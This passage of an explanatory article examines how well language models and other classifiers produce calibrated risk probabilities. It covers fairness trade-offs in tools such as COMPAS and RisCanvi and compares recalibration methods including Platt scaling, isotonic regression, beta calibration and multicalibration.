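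The gaps were smaller for the other models. Other tuned models erred in the same direction, while base models tended to overestimate Black respondents' chances relative to other groups'. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes partly from how widely the scores are spread. If a model gives everyone 50%, it overestimates a group with a base rate of 25% by 25 points and a group with a base rate of 45% by only 5. A tuned model that pushes low chances towards 0% and high ones towards 100% will tend to underestimate the first group relative to the second. An error unrelated to race can therefore affect racial groups differently.

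The 17-point gap compares people with the same true chance, so the spread of the scores does not explain it. The model must have given the wrong weight to race or to facts correlated with it, such as place of birth. Race had the least influence of the ten facts on average, so deleting it from the prompt might not close the gap.

For GPT-4o mini, the differences between racial groups were smaller when the model stated its estimate as a number than when the researchers read its token probabilities. These results cover one question and models from 2024, and Cruz and colleagues expect the pattern to depend heavily on both. A bank using a newer model would have to repeat the test on its own applicants.

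### Adding sex, race or ethnicity to a hospital record

Gao and colleagues added each patient's sex, race or ethnicity to the prompt and measured the ECE for all 660 patients together. The largest change in the study was for heart failure.

| ECE for heart failure | None added | Sex | Race | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, stated | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
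| Llama3-70B, token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, token | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost on the measurements | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.77 to 0.01 probably came from the new wording and not from knowing the patient's sex, and the other results support this. Adding race and ethnicity had almost the same effect on Llama's stated probabilities as adding sex, though they are quite different facts. XGBoost, which could learn from real patients how much each fact matters, hardly changed. Gao and colleagues do not explain the fall, which could also have come from an error in how their software read the replies. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the ward number, would help show whether the new wording alone caused it.

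Even a real improvement of this kind would not show that the estimates are equally good for women and men, because overestimates for one sex can cancel underestimates for the other when a single ECE is calculated for everyone. Testing this would require a separate ECE for each sex, and the results would be very rough with only about 73 cases of heart failure in total.

### Life satisfaction in 66 countries

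Nationality could also matter, because models learn mostly from text from richer countries. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four models on data from 64,000 people in 64 countries who had rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 in the World Values Survey. The models predicted each person's rating from facts such as their income, health and country.

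The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a regression fitted to other people in the survey. Their errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet use. The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjusting for individual circumstances, actual ratings ranged from 2.1 points below those in the United States to 1.0 point above, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. For example, people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were unusually satisfied, but the models predicted about average or lower ratings there.

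Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, ran a similar test with 93,901 people and six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Within income groups, the models' predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's real ratings. Like the survey ratings, all six models' predictions varied more among poorer people than among richer people.

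A good forecaster should produce some compression. If people with the same profile give ratings from 3 to 9, the best single guess for all of them is near the middle, so the guesses vary less than the ratings. Powdthavee notes that ordinary regressions compressed the ratings too. But compression becomes a problem if a government counts low predictions to estimate how many citizens are unhappy, because it will probably find too few.

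Both studies collected single ratings instead of probabilities, so they cannot measure calibration. But they give a reason to doubt that a model calibrated on Americans would also be calibrated on Ethiopians. Asking a model for the chance that a person gives a rating of 4 or lower would test this directly.

### Why calibration within groups can conflict with equal error rates

A score can be calibrated within each group and still seem unfair by another standard. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, an American tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, and a small example shows how that can happen.

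Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives everyone a score of 60% or 20%, and a court treats 60% as high risk. Each group has 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Scored 20% | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| High-risk rating among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
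| Low-risk rating among those who reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The scores are right in both groups, but someone in group 1 who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as someone in group 2 who will not reoffend. This happens because more people in group 1 have a score of 60%, and 40% of the people with that score do not reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If B is a group's base rate, V is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend, and M is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, then the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating is

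B / (1 − B) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − M).

If two groups have different base rates, but the same share of people rated high-risk reoffend in each and the rating misses the same share of reoffenders, then the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk has to differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the first two shares were equal across these groups, Black defendants who did not reoffend would be about 1.6 times as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

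This result assumes that a high-risk rating means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose a tool gives half of one group a score of 80% and the other half a score of 20%. In a second group of 1,000, it gives 320 people a score of 50% and the other 680 a score of about 6%. If all these scores are calibrated and the court's threshold is 40%, the false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in each group. But a high-risk rating means an 80% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

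Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version that does not depend on a threshold. They ask for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Call these averages H and L. The average of calibrated scores equals the base rate, so in each group

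B = B × H + (1 − B) × L, which gives B × (1 − H + L) = L.

If H and L are the same in both groups, B must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where H is 100% and L is 0%. In the example with scores of 60% and 20%, group 1 has an H of 50% and an L of 33%, and group 2 has an H of 40% and an L of 26%.

The proof applies to any source of scores, including a language model or a judge. Unequal error rates between groups are therefore not enough to show that a model is unfair, nor is calibration within each group enough to show that it is fair. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one criterion over the other. Someone who reads a score as a probability needs calibration within groups, because otherwise the same score can correspond to different probabilities in different groups. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care more about error rates.

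The base rates may be wrong. COMPAS measures reoffending by new arrests, and police may arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour. A score can match each group's arrest rate perfectly and still exaggerate how much more crime one group commits.

### Seventy-eight scoring systems for one prisoner

Calibration within groups does not determine which estimate is right for each person in a group. Two equally accurate models can give the same person different risk estimates, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models (2025)* reports that these disagreements affect particular patients, whose predictions can depend on the random number used to start a model's training.

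Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate whether he will return to prison for a new crime within five years, and staff consider the result in reports that can affect parole. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 possible replacements from past records. Each adds up points for a prisoner's characteristics and predicts yes or no. On the records used to build them, all 78 had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

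In a test on 1,881 people released in 2019, two systems chosen at random agreed about 91% of people on average. Models like these could disagree much more often, since two models that are each wrong about 30% of people can disagree about 60% of them if they never make a mistake about the same person. All 78 systems made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people. For the rest, mostly people close to the threshold, the prediction depended on which system the prison chose.

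(These figures describe yes-or-no predictions. Estimates of 10% and 45% both count as "no" at a threshold of 50%, so agreement about the answer can hide a large disagreement about the probability.)

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the systems assigns him. They start from the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A prisoner usually cannot see the scoring rule, so he cannot show that an equally good one would have rated him lower. Their policy automatically gives him what he would have won on appeal by showing this.

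The lowest-risk policy misses more reoffenders than the researchers' single scoring systems, which they fitted without trying to equalise error rates. The single systems wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not return to prison and missed 17% of those who did, while the policy wrongly flagged 28% and missed 31%. Among the 1,881 people, that is about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more missed reoffenders. The policy still missed far fewer than the current version of RisCanvi, which missed 84%.

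The policy was more accurate, at 71% compared with 65%, but part of the gain probably comes from correcting a base rate that was too high. The training records for 2015 to 2018 included only people who had already reoffended, because the others could still reoffend within the five-year period. About 55% of the people in the training data were therefore reoffenders, compared with 29% in the test data, so almost any method that lowered the predictions would have improved accuracy.

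The lowest score is also a poor estimate of the outcome's probability. If ten models' estimates scatter independently around a true risk of 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest will be about 22% on average. Adding more models lowers it further. The policy is better understood as a rule for decisions that punish people, which is how Singh and Castillo defend it, and it could do harm if used to decide who gets help. If a hospital used the lowest of ten estimates to decide whether Ruth needs a nurse's visit, any disagreement among the models would make her less likely to get one.

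### When another model or wording gives another number

Language models make this problem harder because anyone can get a new estimate by changing the model or rewording the prompt. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. Different models made similar predictions, but rewording the prompt changed some predictions from the same model. The models rarely all turned down the same person.

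*The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* points out that how similar the models are depends on how much agreement one would expect by chance. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent. They would agree more often if some questions were easy for both, even if they shared no particular flaw.

Two language models can also disagree because one is less accurate than the other. That differs from predictive multiplicity in the sense of the RisCanvi study, where Singh and Castillo's systems had all reached similar accuracy on the same records. If one chatbot estimates Karl's risk of reoffending at 20% and another estimates it at 40%, one of them may be worse at this task, and only a comparison with outcomes can show which.

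If tests show that two wordings work equally well, averaging their estimates is a sensible response. For estimates a and b and an outcome Y of 0 or 1,

((a + b)/2 − Y)² = ((a − Y)² + (b − Y)²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

The squared error of the average is therefore always lower than the average of the two squared errors, unless the estimates are equal. For Karl's 20% and 40%, it is lower by 0.01 whether he reoffends or not. But averaging does not remove an error that both wordings share, so if both estimates are 15 points too high, the average will be too.

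The lowest-risk policy would be much harder to apply to a language model. The Catalan researchers chose from a fixed list of 78 systems that had each passed the same accuracy test, but there is no limit on the ways to word a question. A defence lawyer who tried enough wordings could probably find one that gave a very low risk, and a prosecutor could find one that gave a high risk. A court that allowed such estimates would need to fix the model and the wording before anyone saw the defendant's estimate.

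## Can recalibration repair the estimates?

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match observed frequencies. Usually someone fits a formula to data on people with known outcomes, then applies it to new people. This can correct an error shared by every wording of a question, which averaging across wordings cannot do. The formula takes only the model's scores as input, so it works even for a chatbot whose token probabilities are hidden.

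Forecaster C from the first section gave 200 patients a 90% chance of returning to hospital and another 800 a 40% chance. The actual return rates were 30% and 5%. Several kinds of recalibration affect these scores as follows.

| Adjustment | The 200 (30% return) | The 800 (5% return) | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Shift the odds from a 50% to a 10% base rate | 50% | 7% | 0.055 | 0.72 | 0.088 |
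| Shift the odds until the average score is 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.019 | 0.72 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 62% | 48% | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) | 30% | 5% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| Isotonic regression | 30% | 5% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.080 |

### Shifting the odds to a known base rate

A hospital usually knows its overall readmission rate, even if nobody has matched C's scores to individual outcomes. That one number is enough for the simplest repair, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor:

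new odds = old odds × [B / (1 − B)] ÷ [A / (1 − A)].

B is the true base rate and A is the base rate that the scores assume. C's scores average 50%, so a natural choice for A is 50%. With B at 10%, the correction multiplies the odds of each score by 1/9. A score of 90% has odds of 9, which fall to 1, a probability of 50%. A score of 40% has odds of 2/3, which fall to 2/27, a probability of about 7%.

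The ECE drops from 0.40 to about 0.055. The new scores still average 15.5% instead of 10%, because the formula wrongly assumes that C's scores would be calibrated in a population where half the patients return. The hospital can fix this, still without using any individual outcomes, by trying different factors until the average score is 10%. The factor that works is about 1/17, which gives scores of 35% and 4%.

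The same repair would have helped the VRAG in Zurich, where 18% of the men reoffended, compared with 31% in Ontario. Adjusting the published forecasts from a base rate of 31% to one of 18% cuts their ECE from about 0.19 to 0.07, though this slightly overstates the improvement because the 18% comes from the same men. Much of the remaining error comes from the seven men in the top bin. Their forecast of 100% has infinite odds, so no factor can change it. Using this method on a chatbot's estimates therefore requires first replacing answers of 0% and 100%, for example with 0.5% and 99.5%.

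The shift works only if the scores are equally good evidence in both populations. It also cannot correct scores that are too extreme or too close together; that requires a second parameter.

### Logistic recalibration and temperature scaling

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits

logit(new score) = α + β × logit(old score)

to people with known outcomes. This is the regression that the first section used to diagnose miscalibration, now used to correct it. For C, α is about −2.62 and β about 0.81. The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so the new log odds are −2.62 + 0.81 × 2.20 = −0.84, or 30%. The same calculation turns 40% into 5%.

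C's perfect result was guaranteed, because a formula with two parameters can always fit two scores exactly, and the test used the same patients as the fit. A real model gives many different scores, and their errors may not follow a straight line in log odds. According to *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019), the method's assumption is justified if the scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with the outcome and people without it.

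Logistic recalibration works well on some language models' estimates. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to the probabilities that seven models reported. Recalibration lowered the Brier scores of the four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, which removed most of their disadvantage against the three trained models. No model's AUC changed by more than 0.003. The four models had therefore ranked the cases much better than their original Brier scores suggested.

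Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides the log odds by a single number T:

logit(new score) = logit(old score) / T.

Temperature scaling adjusts scores after the model has produced them. Its parameter, T, is separate from the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, but no score can cross 50%. This suits a model that is 99% sure of its exam answers and right 80% of the time, but it cannot correct C, whose 90% needs to become 30%. The best-fitting T for C is about 4.7, which gives 62% and 48% and makes the ECE slightly worse.

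Temperature scaling can fail even on scores that are purely overconfident. Forecaster D gave the two groups 46% and 1%, when the true rates were 30% and 5%. Any temperature above 1 moves the 46% towards 50%, further from the true rate of 30%. When an outcome is rare, correcting overconfidence should move estimates towards the base rate, but temperature scaling moves them towards 50%.

### Isotonic regression and beta calibration

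Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the error except that higher scores should never mean lower risk. It finds the non-decreasing function f that minimises

Σ (f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is a person's score and yᵢ is 1 if they had the outcome and 0 if not. The usual algorithm lines people up by score and merges neighbours whenever a lower-scored group has a higher outcome rate than the group above it. Suppose six patients score 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and the third, fifth and sixth return. The patient at 20% returned and the one at 30% did not, so the algorithm merges them and gives both 50%. The two lowest get 0% and the two highest get 100%.

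This small example shows both weaknesses of isotonic regression. It creates ties, and it gives scores of exactly 0% or 100% whenever everyone at one end of the line had the same outcome. The VRAG got its forecast of 100% from nine men in this way. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured the risk from overconfident scores in XGBoost's predictions for 15 data sets. By that measure, the scores were risky on 6 data sets before recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

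Isotonic regression also needs more data than Platt scaling. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of models that predict cancer survival, had about 360 cases for each fit. Platt scaling improved calibration in all three models it was applied to, while isotonic regression failed in four of the five test splits for each model.

Beta calibration is a compromise between the two. It uses three parameters:

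logit(new score) = a × ln(s) − b × ln(1 − s) + c,

where s is the old score. If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling. If they differ, the formula can correct high and low scores by different amounts. Suppose a model's 5% is right but its 95% should be 70%. Beta calibration with a = 1, b = 0.29 and c = 0.04 makes both corrections and turns 50% into 39%. A Platt curve through the same two points would turn 50% into 26%, and only data on people with middling scores can show which is better.

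*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of these methods, lists one advantage of beta calibration over Platt scaling as its ability to leave well-calibrated scores unchanged. This is an advantage over the original form of Platt scaling, which uses the raw score, but the log-odds version above can also leave scores unchanged, with α = 0 and β = 1.

Larger comparisons mostly favour smooth formulas like these. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, in which smooth functions beat methods that sort scores into bins. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five methods on 21 kinds of classifier. Beta calibration improved the log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, in 67% of cases, and Platt scaling improved it in 50%. Neither helped the strongest classifiers much, and both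 sometimes made them worse. None of these classifiers was a chatbot, but the results are a reason to check that scores need recalibrating before changing them.

### Correcting many groups at once

The methods so far treat everyone with the same score alike, so they can't correct errors that differ between groups. Multicalibration can, for a whole list of groups that may overlap. As *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines it, the error for a group g is

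Σ P[score = v | g] × (P[Y = 1 | score = v, g] − v)²,

summed over every score v, and it must be small for every group on the list.

The basic algorithm finds a group and a score where the observed rate differs from the score, changes those people's scores to the observed rate, and repeats. It keeps rechecking the groups because correcting women's scores may make villagers' scores miscalibrated. If a correction changes the scores of a share m of the population by d, the Brier score falls by m × d². The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

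Multicalibration can change the ranking because it uses facts beyond the score. In the previous section's example of 1,000 town patients and 1,000 village patients, correcting the estimates separately for each place raises the AUC from 0.63 to 0.71.

Recalibrating separately for each group takes a lot of data. With 20 groups and 10 score levels, there are 200 rates to estimate. If 100 people in one group share a score level and 30 of them have the outcome, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 40%. Someone also has to choose the groups and record who belongs to them, and calibration isn't guaranteed for any group they leave out.

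Researchers working on language models have so far applied multicalibration mainly to estimates of whether an answer is correct. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is right on average but too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states. The mathematics is the same for estimates about patients, but the results don't show how well multicalibration would work on them.

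### Recalibrating with 10 to 50 patients

In their study of sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia, Bigan and Dufour tested three of these methods on outcome probabilities. The language models' raw scores clustered near 0% and 100%. To recalibrate them, the researchers used only the 10, 20 or 50 patients whose outcomes were already in the prompt. They left out one patient at a time, had the model predict that patient's outcome from the others, and fitted each formula to the results. A group of ten could contain only one death from sepsis. When that patient was left out, only survivors remained, so the researchers set the score to 50%.

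Recalibration lowered the Brier scores to about the level of the best conventional models. But the recalibration methods differed in net benefit, which weighs useful treatments against unnecessary ones. Bigan and Dufour averaged net benefit over the thresholds that doctors might use, such as a 5% to 30% risk of death from sepsis. Isotonic regression and beta calibration did clearly better than Platt scaling, which left the net benefit for stomach cancer and leukaemia lower than it was without recalibration.

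Platt scaling had squeezed all the scores into a narrow range. If every patient's estimate lies between 10% and 14%, a doctor with a threshold of 15% treats nobody and one with a threshold of 5% treats everybody. The Brier score barely penalizes this, because estimates close to the base rate never score very badly. Platt scaling does not always narrow the range, and it didn't with C. When data are scarce, some common software pulls the formula towards giving everyone the same score, which may partly explain the narrowing.

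Isotonic regression slightly lowered the AUC by creating ties, so Bigan and Dufour preferred beta calibration. With GPT-4o, beta calibration gave a reasonable calibration curve on average, but the curves varied a lot between training groups of ten patients. A hospital has only one such group and can't know whether it will produce a good curve. The researchers also point out that their comparison with conventional models is incomplete because they did not recalibrate those models. Doing so might have raised the conventional models' net benefit too.

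### Missed appointments at a children's hospital

Recalibration can still fail with far more data. In *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted which children would miss a scan at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They trained six kinds of model on 138,658 appointments, recalibrated them with isotonic regression, and tested them on the 16,277 appointments of the following months. One of the six was ClinicalBERT, which the researchers call a large language model. It is a small text-reading model that they trained to output a probability, not a chatbot that answers questions.

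Three of the six models were still poorly calibrated for missed appointments after recalibration. XGBoost had the highest AUC at 0.96, and ClinicalBERT had 0.95. Both were accurate when they gave a probability above 90%. Patients missed 89 of the 96 appointments that XGBoost rated this high, and 59 of the 64 that ClinicalBERT did.

A change in the base rate may be part of the reason. The paper's counts imply that patients missed about 2.4% of the appointments in the training data but only 1.5% in the test period. A formula fitted to the earlier appointments would tend to overestimate the risk for the later ones.

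The high AUCs also call for caution because the models may have partly learned when staff record absences, which nobody could know in advance. When a patient misses a scan, the hospital's system replaces the appointment time with the time at which staff recorded the absence. The models used the appointment hour as an input, and the recorded rate of missed appointments was 0.4% in the morning and 5.7% in the afternoon.

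### What recalibration cannot change

Every adjustment in the table leaves C's AUC at 0.72. Any strictly increasing adjustment leaves AUC unchanged because it keeps people in the same order. Isotonic regression can give the same new score to people whose old scores differed, but it cannot reverse their order.

Whether recalibration changes a decision depends on whether the decision uses a ranking or a probability cutoff. A nurse who telephones the 200 patients with the highest scores will call the same people after recalibration, but one who visits everyone with an estimated risk above 20% would make 200 visits instead of 1,000. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that, for models that interpret images, Platt scaling left fixed-quota decisions unchanged in all 88 combinations of model and data source. *SIRF* (2026), a paper on screening online content,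 reduced its model's ECE from 0.176 to 0.029 with Platt scaling but kept using the raw scores because its decisions depended only on the ranking.

Recalibration cannot fix a ranking that is no better than chance. Llama3-70B's estimates for the 660 hospital patients had an AUC of about 0.5, so the best adjustment would give every patient a score close to the base rate, which was 11% for heart failure. These scores would be well calibrated but as useless for choosing patients as forecaster A's.

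For rare outcomes, even a fairly good ranking leaves most warnings wrong. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examines tools that American courts use to label defendants as high-risk for violence before trial. By Bayes' rule, if B is the base rate and LR is the label's likelihood ratio, the share of flagged people who turn out to be violent is

1 / (1 + (1 − B) / (B × LR)).

If 3% of defendants would commit a violent offense and a tool's likelihood ratio is 4, the share of flagged defendants who would commit one is 1 / (1 + 0.97 / 0.12), or about 11%. In a group of 1,000, 30 people would commit a violent offense and 970 would not. A tool that flags 40% of the 30 and 10% of the 970 flags 12 people who would and 97 who would not, so about eight of every nine flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be at least 32, but Pollanen estimates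 that current tools reach 2 to 6.

Pollanen proves that recalibration cannot raise this ratio. If the recalibration function f is strictly increasing, the people with a score above t are exactly the people with a new score above f(t), so the same people are flagged and the same share of them are violent. Recalibration can still correct a misleading 60% estimate to 11%. That would help a judge, who might well not detain someone on an 11% risk.

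An 11% risk is almost four times the base rate, so the label could be useful for offering support. Pollanen does not rule out uses that don't take away anyone's liberty. A court could also flag only the most extreme scores, which might have a higher likelihood ratio, but it would then miss most of the people who go on to be violent.

One objection is that the 3% base rate comes from people whom judges released, and those they detained may have been more dangerous. Pollanen replies that doubling the rate to 6% would still require a ratio of about 16. The missing outcomes are also a problem for recalibration, because a court that only learns what happens with the people it releases cannot check whether a formula fitted to them works for those it detains.

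Better ranking requires better information, and unequal policing can make the information worse. In an invented example, Pollanen describes two groups in which 3% of people would be violent and a tool flags 62% of those. In the more heavily policed group, people who would not be violent have more arrests on record, so the tool flags 15% of them, compared with 1% in the other group. A flag is right 11% of the time in the more heavily policed group and 64% of the time in the other. Recalibrating each group separately would give the right percentages, but it would not recover the information that the extra arrests obscured.

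### How many outcomes does it take?

The main difficulty in recalibration is getting enough known outcomes. Even estimating the base rate takes many of them. If 10 of 100 patients return, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 17% for the true rate. With 100 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 8% to 12%. Estimating a slope takes more data, and fitting a full isotonic curve or recalibrating for a list of groups takes much more. For rare outcomes, the number of people who have the outcome matters most, because 1,000 patients with only five cases provide little information about who is at risk.

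About 100 examples can be enough to recalibrate estimates when the outcome is common. *Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating whether a chatbot's answers are correct, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.271 on new subjects. Platt scaling with about 100 labelled answers from the new subject cut this to 0.050, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.080. These results are for confidence in answers rather than individual risk, and wrong answers are usually much more common than readmissions or violent offenses.

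Someone with enough outcomes to recalibrate a language model can also use them to train their own model. In Bigan and Dufour's study, the language models' advantage in ranking patients had disappeared once the trained models had data on about 50 patients, and recalibration cannot restore it.

No study here shows when to switch from a recalibrated chatbot to a local model. With a few dozen outcomes, the data can support little more than shifting the estimates to match the known base rate. With several hundred people who had the outcome, it makes sense to train a local model too and compare it with the recalibrated chatbot on people whose data were not used to fit either one. The local model should be simple to reduce the risk of overfitting, which occurred with the diabetes model from Thessaloniki.

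A logistic regression can combine the chatbot's score with age, earlier admissions and a few other facts. Unlike plain recalibration, this can improve the ranking of people by risk. The classifier described earlier, which is trained on a language model's internal representations, is also fitted to outcomes but needs many more of them.

### Training a model to state better numbers

Instead of correcting a model's numbers afterwards, developers can train the model to write better ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this for answer confidence. The model answers a question and then gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Before it writes the number, it has a probability qᵢ for each possible number i, and training minimises

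Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. It is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its number at random with those probabilities.

The model minimizes its expected penalty by putting all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is η, the expected penalty for writing i is (η − i/100)² + η(1 − η). The second term doesn't depend on i, so the best choice is the i that makes the first term smallest. For a two-thirds chance, that is 67.

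The training takes only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. Averaged over five sets of questions, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.28 to 0.11 and raised its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.59 to 0.67. The ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on the kind of question used in training, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on one of the other sets. Qwen 2.5 7B improved much less, with its average ECE falling from 0.38 to 0.29.

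Unlike Platt scaling, the training changes the model itself, so it can improve the ranking as well as the calibration. The proof would also hold if y recorded whether a patient returned to hospital instead of whether an answer was right. But Li and colleagues did not test this, and learning when it tends to get trivia wrong does not teach a model how often frail patients return. Training it to estimate that would require patients' outcomes, just as recalibration does.

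### Asking for several estimates

A patient at home has no outcome data to recalibrate with, so a better prompt would be the most convenient repair. One option is to ask for several estimates and average them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One prompt describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked for one number. When the prompt requested five numbers with a weight for each, its estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

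Jhang found no general benefit from asking models for five estimates instead of one. In problems that supply a base rate and a test's accuracy, so that Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, the models were already nearly perfect with one estimate. Asking for five raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 1 point and slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's. In another task, the models were told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. Asking for five estimates raised gpt-oss-120b's error by about 11 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4 points.

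A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking the models to attach weights to their five estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points. Using those weights to average the estimates, instead of counting them equally, changed the error by only 0.05 points. The order in which the estimates are requested may matter too. In a pilot with GPT-4o mini, the average error was 11 points for a single number, 19 for five numbers, and 7 when the model gave its best estimate first and then five in ascending order. But the pilot used only four problems for each version, so these differences could be due to chance.

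Five estimates in one reply are also likely to share any error about the base rate, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. A user who knows the base rate can do better by adjusting the odds for it with a calculator. Putting the base rate in the prompt is less reliable, because in the tests with the professor called Jason it had little effect on the models' answers once the description fitted a stereotype.

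### When the population, the prompt or the model changes

A recalibration formula is specific to one population, one prompt and one version of a model. In the first section, a second hospital used forecaster B's method and found that patients returned at half the expected rates, 15% for frail patients and 2.5% for the others. Adjusting B's odds for a base rate of 5% instead of 10% gives 17% and 2.4%, close to the observed rates. To make this adjustment, the second hospital would need to know only its own readmission rate.

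That works because the rates fell by about the same proportion in both groups. Suppose instead that the first hospital starts sending nurses to frail patients, and their rate falls from 30% to 15% while the other patients' rate stays at 5%. The base rate is now 7%. Shifting the odds to match it gives estimates of 22% and 3.4%, which are too high for the frail patients and too low for everyone else. Any risk score that people act on has this problem, because successful action makes the old formula wrong. To correct the estimates, the hospital would need new outcome data for both groups.

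A recalibration formula fitted to one prompt can make the estimates worse if the prompt changes. Llama3-70B's stated probabilities for heart failure seem to have averaged about 88% with the original prompt and about 10% once the prompt included the patient's sex. An average of 10% is already close to the true rate of 11%, but a formula that lowers 88% to 11% would lower 10% to about 0.2%.

New model versions raise the same problem, and users of commercial models do not control when new versions arrive. Bigan and Dufour used a dated version of GPT-4o and note that continued access to it depends entirely on OpenAI. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep the same version indefinitely.

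If the hospital has kept the patients' records, it can run the new model on them with the new prompt and refit the formula to the old outcomes the same day. It has to wait for new outcomes only if the patients or their treatment change.
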